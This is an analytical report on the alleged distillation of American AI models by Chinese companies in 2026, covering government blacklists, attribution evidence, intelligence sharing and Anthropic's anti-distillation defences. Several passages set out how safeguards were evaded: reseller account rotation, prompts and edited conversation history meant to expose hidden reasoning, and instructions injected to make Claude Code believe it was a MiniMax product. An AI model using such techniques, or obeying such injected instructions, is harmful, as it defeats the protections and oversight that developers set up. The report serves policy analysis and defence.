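# Blacklisting companies suspected of extracting AI capabilities, and intelligence sharing with AI developers

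## What capability extraction is, and what a government blacklist does

Capability extraction means collecting answers in bulk from someone else's AI model and training another model on them. In February 2026 the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accused Chinese companies of breaking the developers' rules by doing this. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming six companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Some lawmakers and policy researchers want the US government to go further and blacklist such companies, which means putting them on a list that carries legal consequences. The government has also begun passing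 intelligence on Chinese AI work to private developers, who hold much of the evidence against the accused companies.

### How distillation works

The underlying technique is called distillation, which means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants a small model that can solve timetable problems. It writes 50,000 of them and sends each to the teacher. One problem is to work out how long a train takes if it leaves at 9.40 and arrives at 13.05. The teacher replies that three hours bring the clock to 12.40 and another 25 minutes bring it to 13.05, so the journey lasts 3 hours 25 minutes. The developer stores each question with its worked answer. It then trains the student by showing it each question and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the teacher's working becomes a more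 probable reply. After enough pairs, the student can solve timetable problems it wasn't trained on. Much of what it learns comes from the working, so the developer wants the teacher's reasoning as well as the final answer.

In the older form of the technique, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible output, as *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains. An outsider who queries a closed model, one that people can use only through its owner's service without receiving the weights, normally gets only the text. Strong models can also act as graders. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well.

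Distillation is common. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics routinely distil commercial models in their research, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI's Sam Altman that xAI had distilled OpenAI models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that even the September advisory describes distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, so the accusation has to rest on something besides the use of distillation.

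### What makes extraction unauthorised

Unauthorised extraction is distillation that breaks the model owner's rules, typically done in bulk and through disguised accounts. The large American providers forbid customers to use outputs to train a competing model, so a distiller who does so breaks a contract. Most of the disputed campaigns allegedly also used false identities and evaded country limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Developers there can get round such limits by buying account access from resellers. A reseller spreads the traffic over many accounts, mixes it with unrelated customers' requests and replaces each account that the provider bans.

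A single query rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which an ordinary user might also send. The company looks for tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill.

The word "theft" comes up constantly in this debate, but it blurs a difference between stealing a model and distilling one that matters for policy. To steal a model, an intruder has to copy the file that contains its weights, which Toner puts at probably several terabytes for a leading system. The thief can then run or modify the model without the research team and the months of training that produced it. A distiller gets only the model's answers, and still needs a model of its own, chips to train it on and people who know how. Distillation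 lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the work of developing a model.

It is doubtful that anyone owns a model's answers. As Sokhansanj explains, copyright protects outputs only where a human has contributed enough authorship; patents cover methods that a distiller does not copy; and trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, whereas a provider sends these answers to anyone with an account. Providers have a better legal case against distillers who disguise themselves. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, generally does not cover a mere breach of terms, but it may cover someone who uses false credentials to regain access after a ban. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* calls these campaigns intellectual-property theft at scale, but concedes that treating extracted capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel reading of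 the law. Sokhansanj's position is stronger, at least under current law.

Critics also point out that American developers trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, perhaps often against the sites' wishes. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* answers that the Chinese campaigns involved thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has a separate security interest regardless of the developers' past conduct. This is a fair defence of acting against fraud, but it does little to support the idea that a developer owns what its model writes.

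How much a student model gains is also in dispute. Anthropic says the accused companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek, whose models are among China's strongest, accounted for far fewer of the exchanges Anthropic counted than the other two companies it accused. Some later evidence suggests that distillation matters more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. That detail came from one anonymous person. If it is right, distillation was important enough to delay a release, but we still don't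 know what share of the model's ability came from American answers.

### The kinds of list

Advocates of a government response tend to favour national-security powers over the courts, because the property claims are weak and people in China are hard to prosecute. Just Security makes this argument explicitly. The US government has several kinds of list, with very different effects.

| Kind of list | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who decides |
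|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control list (the Entity List) | Sending the company covered US goods, software or technology without a licence | Suppliers of those items, in the US and abroad | The End-User Review Committee, a panel of US agencies |
| Blocking sanctions | Dealing with the company or its property; holders must freeze what lies within US reach | US persons and holders of such property | The President, usually under a 1977 emergency-powers law; the Treasury administers the sanctions |
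| Public naming | Nothing | Nobody in law, though customers, investors and foreign governments may react | The agency that publishes the warning |
| Procurement ban | Government purchases covered by the ban | Government buyers | Congress or the executive; the Defense Department keeps one list, of Chinese military companies, that triggers such limits |

The Treasury keeps a further list that restricts certain Chinese companies' access to US capital markets.

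The Entity List affects an AI developer mainly by restricting its access to chips. Once the Commerce Department lists a company, suppliers need a licence to provide it with covered items, and the department can make refusal the default. The list restricts what others supply to the company, so it can still release models. Zhipu has been listed since January 2025, for reasons other than distillation, and still publishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A listing by itself also doesn't cut off computing power that a company rents abroad. A separate Commerce rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of such power in overseas data centres, The Business Times reports.

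Blocking sanctions reach much further, affecting payments, hosting and licensing agreements. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that they would raise hard questions for American firms whose products run on a sanctioned company's open-weight model. Public naming is the mildest measure. It requires little of a government and obliges nobody to act, but a bank or a foreign ministry may well treat an advisory signed by the FBI as a finding of guilt.

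Advocates and sceptics disagree about what a listing is for. Just Security would start with the Entity List and move to sanctions only if the company carried on, with stated conditions for easing the restrictions at every step. On this view, most of the pressure comes from the threat of further penalties, and a government that imposed every penalty at once would have nothing left to bargain with. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. As of October 2026, the United States had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), so the dispute was still largely hypothetical.

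### Who knows what

Blacklisting a company requires attribution, the judgement that the company was responsible for a particular set of queries. Developers and intelligence agencies each have part of the information needed to make that judgement.

A developer can read the prompts sent to its service, compare payment methods and network addresses, and notice when 300 accounts become active in the same minute. Often it then finds that the accounts belong to a reseller. It can ban them, but it cannot inspect the reseller's records to find out who bought the answers. An intelligence agency may be able to find out, since it can intercept messages and recruit informants. Toner urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to investigate whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns, whether their government helps, and whether internal emails or memos set out the plans. An agency, however,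 does not routinely see the queries that reach a private company's servers. Developers can sometimes identify users without an agency's help. Anthropic reports tracing some accounts to individual researchers by request metadata alone.

Information can pass from agency to company, from company to agency, or between companies.

Agencies have long warned companies about hackers, and in April 2026 the White House extended the practice to distillation. Its science office promised in a memorandum (the April memo) to tell American AI companies about foreign extraction attempts, "including the tactics employed and actors involved" (quoted in Just Security). In December the NSA said it was working with AI developers against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

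The CIA has apparently gone beyond warnings and is giving leading American developers top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work to help them keep their lead, according to a Washington Post report of 8 December excerpted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). This appears to break with a long-standing policy that spy agencies do not give foreign trade secrets to private American companies for commercial advantage. President Obama put the policy in writing in 2014, and President Biden repeated it in 2022. One current and two former officials confirmed the briefings, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026), and officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the recipients. The Post could not establish which of them take part or how detailed the material is, and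 the CIA declined to explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order. Warning a company that a reseller is harvesting its model's answers helps it defend itself, but telling it where Chinese developers have got stuck could help it decide what to build next, which is much closer to what the old policy ruled out.

Companies mostly share information with agencies voluntarily. Anthropic shares technical indicators of extraction with "relevant authorities", and a bill before Congress would set up a confidential channel for such reports. An agency that receives a report can match an account against what it already knows about a firm, or it can simply repeat the report. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an advisory only restates a developer's complaint, which adds no evidence, or draws on intercepted messages, which may add a great deal.

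Companies also have reason to warn one another, since a reseller that loses its accounts with one provider can move to the next. But they are competitors, and their lawyers worry that sharing information could raise competition-law problems. Toner had heard in private conversations that legal departments advise companies to limit what they share about distillation, and she asked the Justice Department for guidance. Others want Congress to add a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability for sharing security data.

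### Mistakes, and harm at home

One of two recurring worries in these cases is that the government will list the wrong company, or the right one for the wrong reasons, and that the company will have little means of correcting the mistake. Resellers mix their customers' traffic on purpose, so innocent queries and extraction can come from the same network. Toner expects many measures against distillation to flag legitimate users as well. A misjudged customer may lose its account, and a listed company may lose its chip supply.

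Due process protects against such errors by letting the accused party learn the case against it, answer it, and have the decision reviewed. Listings offer less of this than a trial would. To add a company to the Entity List, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Just Security, which supports listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, calls that a relatively low threshold. The evidence behind listings and sanctions is undisclosed and often classified, and a company can hardly rebut an intercepted message it isn't allowed to read. Agencies have good reason for secrecy, because disclosure can expose an informant or show a reseller how to avoid detection. Publishing a summary of the grounds without revealing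 the sources would partly solve this problem.

The other worry is competition inside the United States. Sokhansanj fears that badly aimed measures would entrench the few developers with the most computing power and user data, and keep legitimate open models off the market. Intelligence briefings raise a similar problem, because start-ups that aren't invited get no help. TechSpot notes that past presidents and agency heads kept the CIA from giving this kind of help, partly for fear of distorting domestic markets. Strong sanctions could also hurt American companies that had no part in any extraction. Some build on Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and good, and sanctions could leave them needing replacements.

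The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sees greater danger in waiting. It draws a comparison with equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone carriers kept buying after an official warning in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. Acting early would spare companies some of that expense, but it would give investigators less time to test the evidence first. Just Security recommends limiting the disruption with wind-down periods and general licences, which are standing permissions for specified dealings with a sanctioned party.

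## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accuse Chinese developers, February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party about DeepSeek, and Google published a threat report describing attempts to copy its Gemini models. Anthropic's disclosure, on 23 February, was by far the most detailed. It named three Chinese companies and gave a count for each.

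### The three disclosures

OpenAI's letter became public through Bloomberg News, which saw a copy. Citing Bloomberg, Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round OpenAI's defences. OpenAI said DeepSeek was doing this to train the next generation of R1, its best-known reasoning model. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. The letter was also a piece of advocacy. Its full title, which Yusuf Mahmood gives in written testimony to the same committee, ends "on Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

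Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini usually gives users a summary of its reasoning, but these prompts tried to make it write out its full reasoning in the user's language. The questions covered so many subjects that Google thought someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) doesn't name a company or country behind the campaign. Google attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It also reports that Chinese state-backed hackers used Gemini for tasks such as reconnaissance and writing code, but it had seen no direct attacks on its models from such groups.

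Google is routinely counted among the companies that accused Chinese developers. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reported extraction by Chinese firms, and Mahmood told the House committee much the same. Both cite this Google document, which does not support the claim, though Google may know more than it published. Anthropic's accusation has also been overstated. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic had alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

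Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described Google's publication as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero, and called its talk of theft "somewhat loaded". The same caution applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were also reporting on their own competitors.

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, divided very unevenly.

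| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence Anthropic gives for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and timing across accounts; metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks; coding; data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
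| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks | Metadata and infrastructure; timing against the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. But DeepSeek's prompts may have been unusually useful for their number. DeepSeek used some to have Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and others to get uncontroversial ways to handle questions about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the latter replies to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

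### From odd traffic to a named company

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 per account. Anthropic did not give the period, but if it was three months, the average account sent about seven queries a day, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. Moonshot's accounts were much busier than this average. It used "hundreds" of them, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 queries each.

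Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes later campaigns in which the number of requests per account varied even more. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, sent about 270 per account over 20 days. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts sent around 850 requests each per day. A daily cap on each account might have stopped Alibaba but would have had little effect on Moonshot.

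Investigators therefore look for accounts that behave alike. DeepSeek's accounts sent Anthropic synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, which suggested that one operator was spreading the work among them. This is good evidence of coordination, but accounts can be coordinated for purposes other than distillation. The September report describes a Chinese app studio that ran a dating scam through more than 20 apps, on which Claude posed as real people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That was some fifteen times as many messages as Anthropic had counted from DeepSeek in February. The studio used resellers to rotate its access and get round Anthropic's country limits.

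To tell extraction from other abuse, Anthropic has to check whether the prompts repeat and whether they ask for good training material. Request metadata, the technical information that arrives with each query, may then help it work out who is responsible. Anthropic does not explain what its metadata contained, but it could have included a folder name with an employee's user name in it. Metadata that leads to a particular researcher, as Anthropic says it did for DeepSeek, is much stronger evidence than a network address.

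Addresses and accounts are weak evidence of who sent a query, because customers of the same reseller share them. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

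Timing can help identify which company is behind a campaign. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched the timing of the traffic to MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. I think the match with MiniMax's plans is better evidence, because many ordinary customers also switch to a new model as soon as it comes out.

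Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is stronger evidence if the partners reached their conclusions independently. Anthropic was already sending technical indicators to other developers, and a partner that searches its logs for those indicators will tend to find the same actors.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anyone can look up MiniMax's product plans and Moonshot's senior staff, but only Anthropic has the logs to compare them with. It does not name the partners. Anthropic assigned the "high confidence" rating itself, and it has not published how often such judgements turn out to be wrong. It published domain names and a network address that other investigators could follow up for the dating scam, but only counts and descriptions for the extraction campaigns.

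Like the agencies, Anthropic has reason not to publish everything, but an independent auditor could inspect the logs under a confidentiality agreement. Toner proposes such auditors to verify sensitive information about how developers manage their own risks, but the arrangement would work just as well for checking accusations of extraction.

I doubt that Anthropic invented or wholly misread campaigns it describes in this much detail. I am less sure that it attributed every exchange to the right company.

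### Seven companies by September

By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Five of them also appear in the US agencies' advisory of that month.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
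| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | No count given | |
| SenseTime | No count given | |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February figure. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the companies are hard to rank because their figures cover different periods.

The totals also mix several activities. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's written reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models, and also used Claude to help build its model development software. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected, but also had it grade answers from another American developer's model. These uses may all break Anthropic's rules, but they don't all copy Claude's abilities in the same way.

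Two companies had found ways to obtain Claude's answers from other people's conversations with it. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from apps and routing services between users and Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax owns a reseller through a shell company that hides the connection. The reseller offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to harvest the conversations. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also profit simply from selling access to American models in China.

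Moonshot and DeepSeek are accused of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers believed they were reading answers from its model, Kimi, and Moonshot saved at least some of the conversations for training. Xiaomi also replayed its users' sessions through Claude, but apparently kept the results for training and did not show them to the users.

As a result, an American company received very sensitive foreign material. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed a session that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from such investigations with authorities where appropriate, but it does not list what it passed on in these cases.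 A developer that investigates extraction may therefore hold information that would interest an intelligence agency, including information about people who did not know they were using its product. It also learns a good deal about how its competitors train their models.

### What a model's answers can prove

Someone without access to a developer's logs can still test the accused company's model by asking it questions. Users sometimes post screenshots of a Chinese model's replies that give its name as Claude, but these are weak evidence that the company extracted Claude's capabilities.

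A language model has no memory of its training, so when someone asks its name, it produces a likely continuation of the conversation. The web contains many copied conversations in which the assistant's name is Claude. A developer that trains on web pages can pick these up without sending Anthropic a query. It can also get them from a public dataset or a vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did. If Anthropic is right about the relays, some customers who thought they were talking to Kimi were talking to Claude, so the name they were given was correct.

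A company may have trained its model on Claude's answers even if the model identifies itself correctly. A developer that has collected a million answers from Claude can use a one-line program to replace Claude's name with its own before training.

A more careful test would compare the suspect model's style, reasoning habits and unusual mistakes with those of the supposed teacher. It would also have to include models known never to have trained on the teacher's outputs, to measure how much resemblance occurs without such training. Such models are getting harder to find. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis of Anthropic's accusation, points out that some very prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini. Developers who train on data from projects like that may pick up traces of an American model indirectly.

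Even a perfect output test would show only that the teacher model's text got into the student model's training data, not who collected the text or whether they used false accounts. Output tests could therefore support a case built on account records, but I would not want a government to blacklist a company based on a test alone.

### Anthropic's October defences

On 12 October Anthropic announced new defences. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence suggesting a drop of around 90 to 99 percent in the data distillers were harvesting. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted was 10 to 100 times lower. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The two figures are arithmetically equivalent, but the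 one Reuters quotes covers only Claude's reasoning, and a distiller can also train on final answers.

Hiding a model's full reasoning can make distillation less effective. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a test in which Anthropic trained student models on output from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. One trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 percentage points lower. We can't tell how much the student gained overall without its score before training, but a distiller limited to summaries would evidently still have a capable model.

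Anthropic's defences have three parts, as 许 explains:

- **Access to reasoning.** Claude's full reasoning is encrypted, and distillers had been altering the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal it. API accounts (the kind that software uses to query Claude) can no longer make such changes on the newest models if they date from after 31 August 2026. Older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
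- **Filtering.** A two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests into suspect and ordinary, blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, below 0.1%.
- **Cost.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

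Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It concedes that these measures require some developers to update their software, and that legitimate customers now pay for requests the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. I think this gives Anthropic's account some credibility, since distillers are paying customers and it could have kept their money by finding less extraction.

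Stronger defences at one developer may send distillers to another. Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu had tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

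### What a 0.1% error rate means

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a system that screens a million innocent customers would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. At a lower rate, it would flag fewer.

Even when the classifier's accuracy stays the same, the share of flagged customers who are innocent depends on how many accounts belong to distillers. Suppose the same system catches 90% of distillers' accounts. If there are 24,000 of them among the million innocent customers, it catches 21,600, and the 1,000 innocent customers it flags make up about 4% of everyone flagged. If there are only 240, it catches 216, and about 82% of the flagged customers are innocent.

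Anthropic's classifier classifies individual requests, so its error rate is per request rather than per customer. If it wrongly blocks one innocent request in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a customer who sends 670 innocent requests has a 49% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors probably cluster, so most people will never encounter one, while a teacher who keeps asking for fully worked solutions may encounter them every day.

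An error rate of one in a thousand still seems reasonable for a classifier that blocks questions. A wrongly blocked customer can rephrase the question or complain, and loses a little time and money.

A sanction is different, partly because it does much more harm and the harm is harder to undo. A blacklisted company may lose suppliers and investors long before anyone reviews the decision, and they may not come back. The classifier also only flags requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning, and doesn't identify the company behind them. It could be right about a million requests while an investigator attributes them all to the wrong company. Anthropic has published no error rate for attribution, and it would struggle to calculate one, because the accused companies rarely confirm or disprove its accusations.

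Anthropic named companies over 13 million suspicious queries, not just a few requests flagged by a classifier, and nobody sends that many by accident. The serious risk for a sanctions official is a mistake about who sent them, and a low false-positive rate does not reduce that risk.

### How much the accused companies gained

Toner doubts that extraction is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, but she told the Senate that the evidence of extraction is strong and that it clearly helps them. She also warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come solely from theft, as she considers Chinese AI researchers innovative.

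Extraction is only one of the ways know-how leaks. Toner cites an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information, much of it about AI chips, while he worked at Google. In April hackers stole four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. When a Chinese model improves quickly, it is very hard for outsiders to tell which of these contributed, if any.

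Anthropic supports US controls on chip exports, and critics cite good Chinese models as evidence that the controls have failed. In February Anthropic argued that these models instead support the case for controls, because they depend in part on answers from American ones and because large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. The argument is coherent, but it means that Anthropic, which counted the exchanges, also benefits politically if people believe they matter.

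The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the accused companies gained. Toner notes that leading developers train on several trillion words. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February contained 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words, or 0.4% of a four-trillion-word collection. Even that small a share could matter, because developers tend to use worked answers late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can change what a model does. Anthropic says in its September report that distillation in its own research produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected, but it does not give the measurements.

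Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help someone acquire dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning carries over to other tasks. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. If this is right, extraction could be a security problem even if it contributes only modestly to China's overall progress.

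The cleanest way to measure the gain would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without. Only the accused companies have the data and partly trained models to do this, and they have little reason to publish the result. The closest any of them has come to a disclosure is a paper, cited by Mahmood, in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. Mahmood calls R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. DeepSeek's description falls short of an admission, because "external data" could mean anything from a public collection of maths problems to answers bought from a reseller.

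## US agencies name six companies: the April memo and the September advisory

The US government went from a general warning to naming companies in less than five months. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memo to federal agencies. In it he accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, as Asia Times reported. In an advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies and listed the American models each had allegedly used.

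### The April memo and the July charge against Moonshot

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the four commitments Kratsios made. The government would tell American AI companies who was extracting their models' capabilities and how. It would help the companies coordinate their defences and work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping extraction. It would also explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Kratsios wrote that models built through extraction don't fully reproduce the originals, but can do about as well on selected benchmarks at a lower cost.

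The promise to "explore" penalties committed the government to very little. IAPS wanted specific accountability mechanisms and further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. But the State Department acted at once. On 24 April it reportedly told its staff abroad to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February. The agencies may have checked Anthropic's work and agreed with it, or they may only have passed it on.

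President Trump was due in Beijing the month after the April memo to seek economic concessions, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted. The September advisory also came out shortly before planned talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. The timing gave the White House a reason to publish the charges, and possibly a reason to hold back penalties, though it doesn't make the charges false. The government had still not put DeepSeek on the Entity List over distillation.

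In a post on X on 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to develop its new model, Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal extraction platform that let it switch quickly between ways of accessing American models. He also said the company had trained models on Nvidia's advanced GB300 servers, which it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. He did not explain how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not reply to Johnson before publication.

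Anthropic had put Fable on general release on 9 June, only 43 days earlier. Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and training a model that size from scratch takes longer than six weeks. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers only late in K3's training, though worked answers tend to be most useful then. Anthropic later attributed more than 23 million exchanges from May to July to Moonshot, which makes the charge more believable. But the White House may have relied on the same logs, so the two accusations may not be independent evidence. The claim about the servers must have another source, because Anthropic can't see which machines Moonshot trains on.

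### What the agencies allege against each company

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses the six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. It gives much more detail about some companies than others. The entry for Z.AI below also draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

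| Company | Period alleged | American models listed | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve entries from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Training R1 and V3 in reasoning, legal work, writing and acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, including Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 | Software engineering, maths and training methods |
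| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, creation of images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Improving its M2 model in reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five from the GPT-5 series | Improving its Step 4 model in coding and agent work |
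| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Some of the conduct described in the advisory is not distillation. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check MiniMax's own software. This would break Anthropic's rules, but it need not involve training a model on the results. MiniMax also allegedly put instructions in its prompts to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

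The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because volume alone doesn't show how much a model gained. Just Security, which supports sanctions, wrote after the April memo that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The agencies' account of the six companies contains no measurement that would change that assessment.

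The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, though they don't estimate that cost. DeepSeek calculated the figure in its technical report on V3 by pricing about 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. It said in the report that this covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. So the agencies are right that $5.6 million isn't the full cost of V3, but DeepSeek had already said so.

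### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies state their charges against the companies without qualification, but say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the standard scale that US intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they saw a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the Chinese government did not know.

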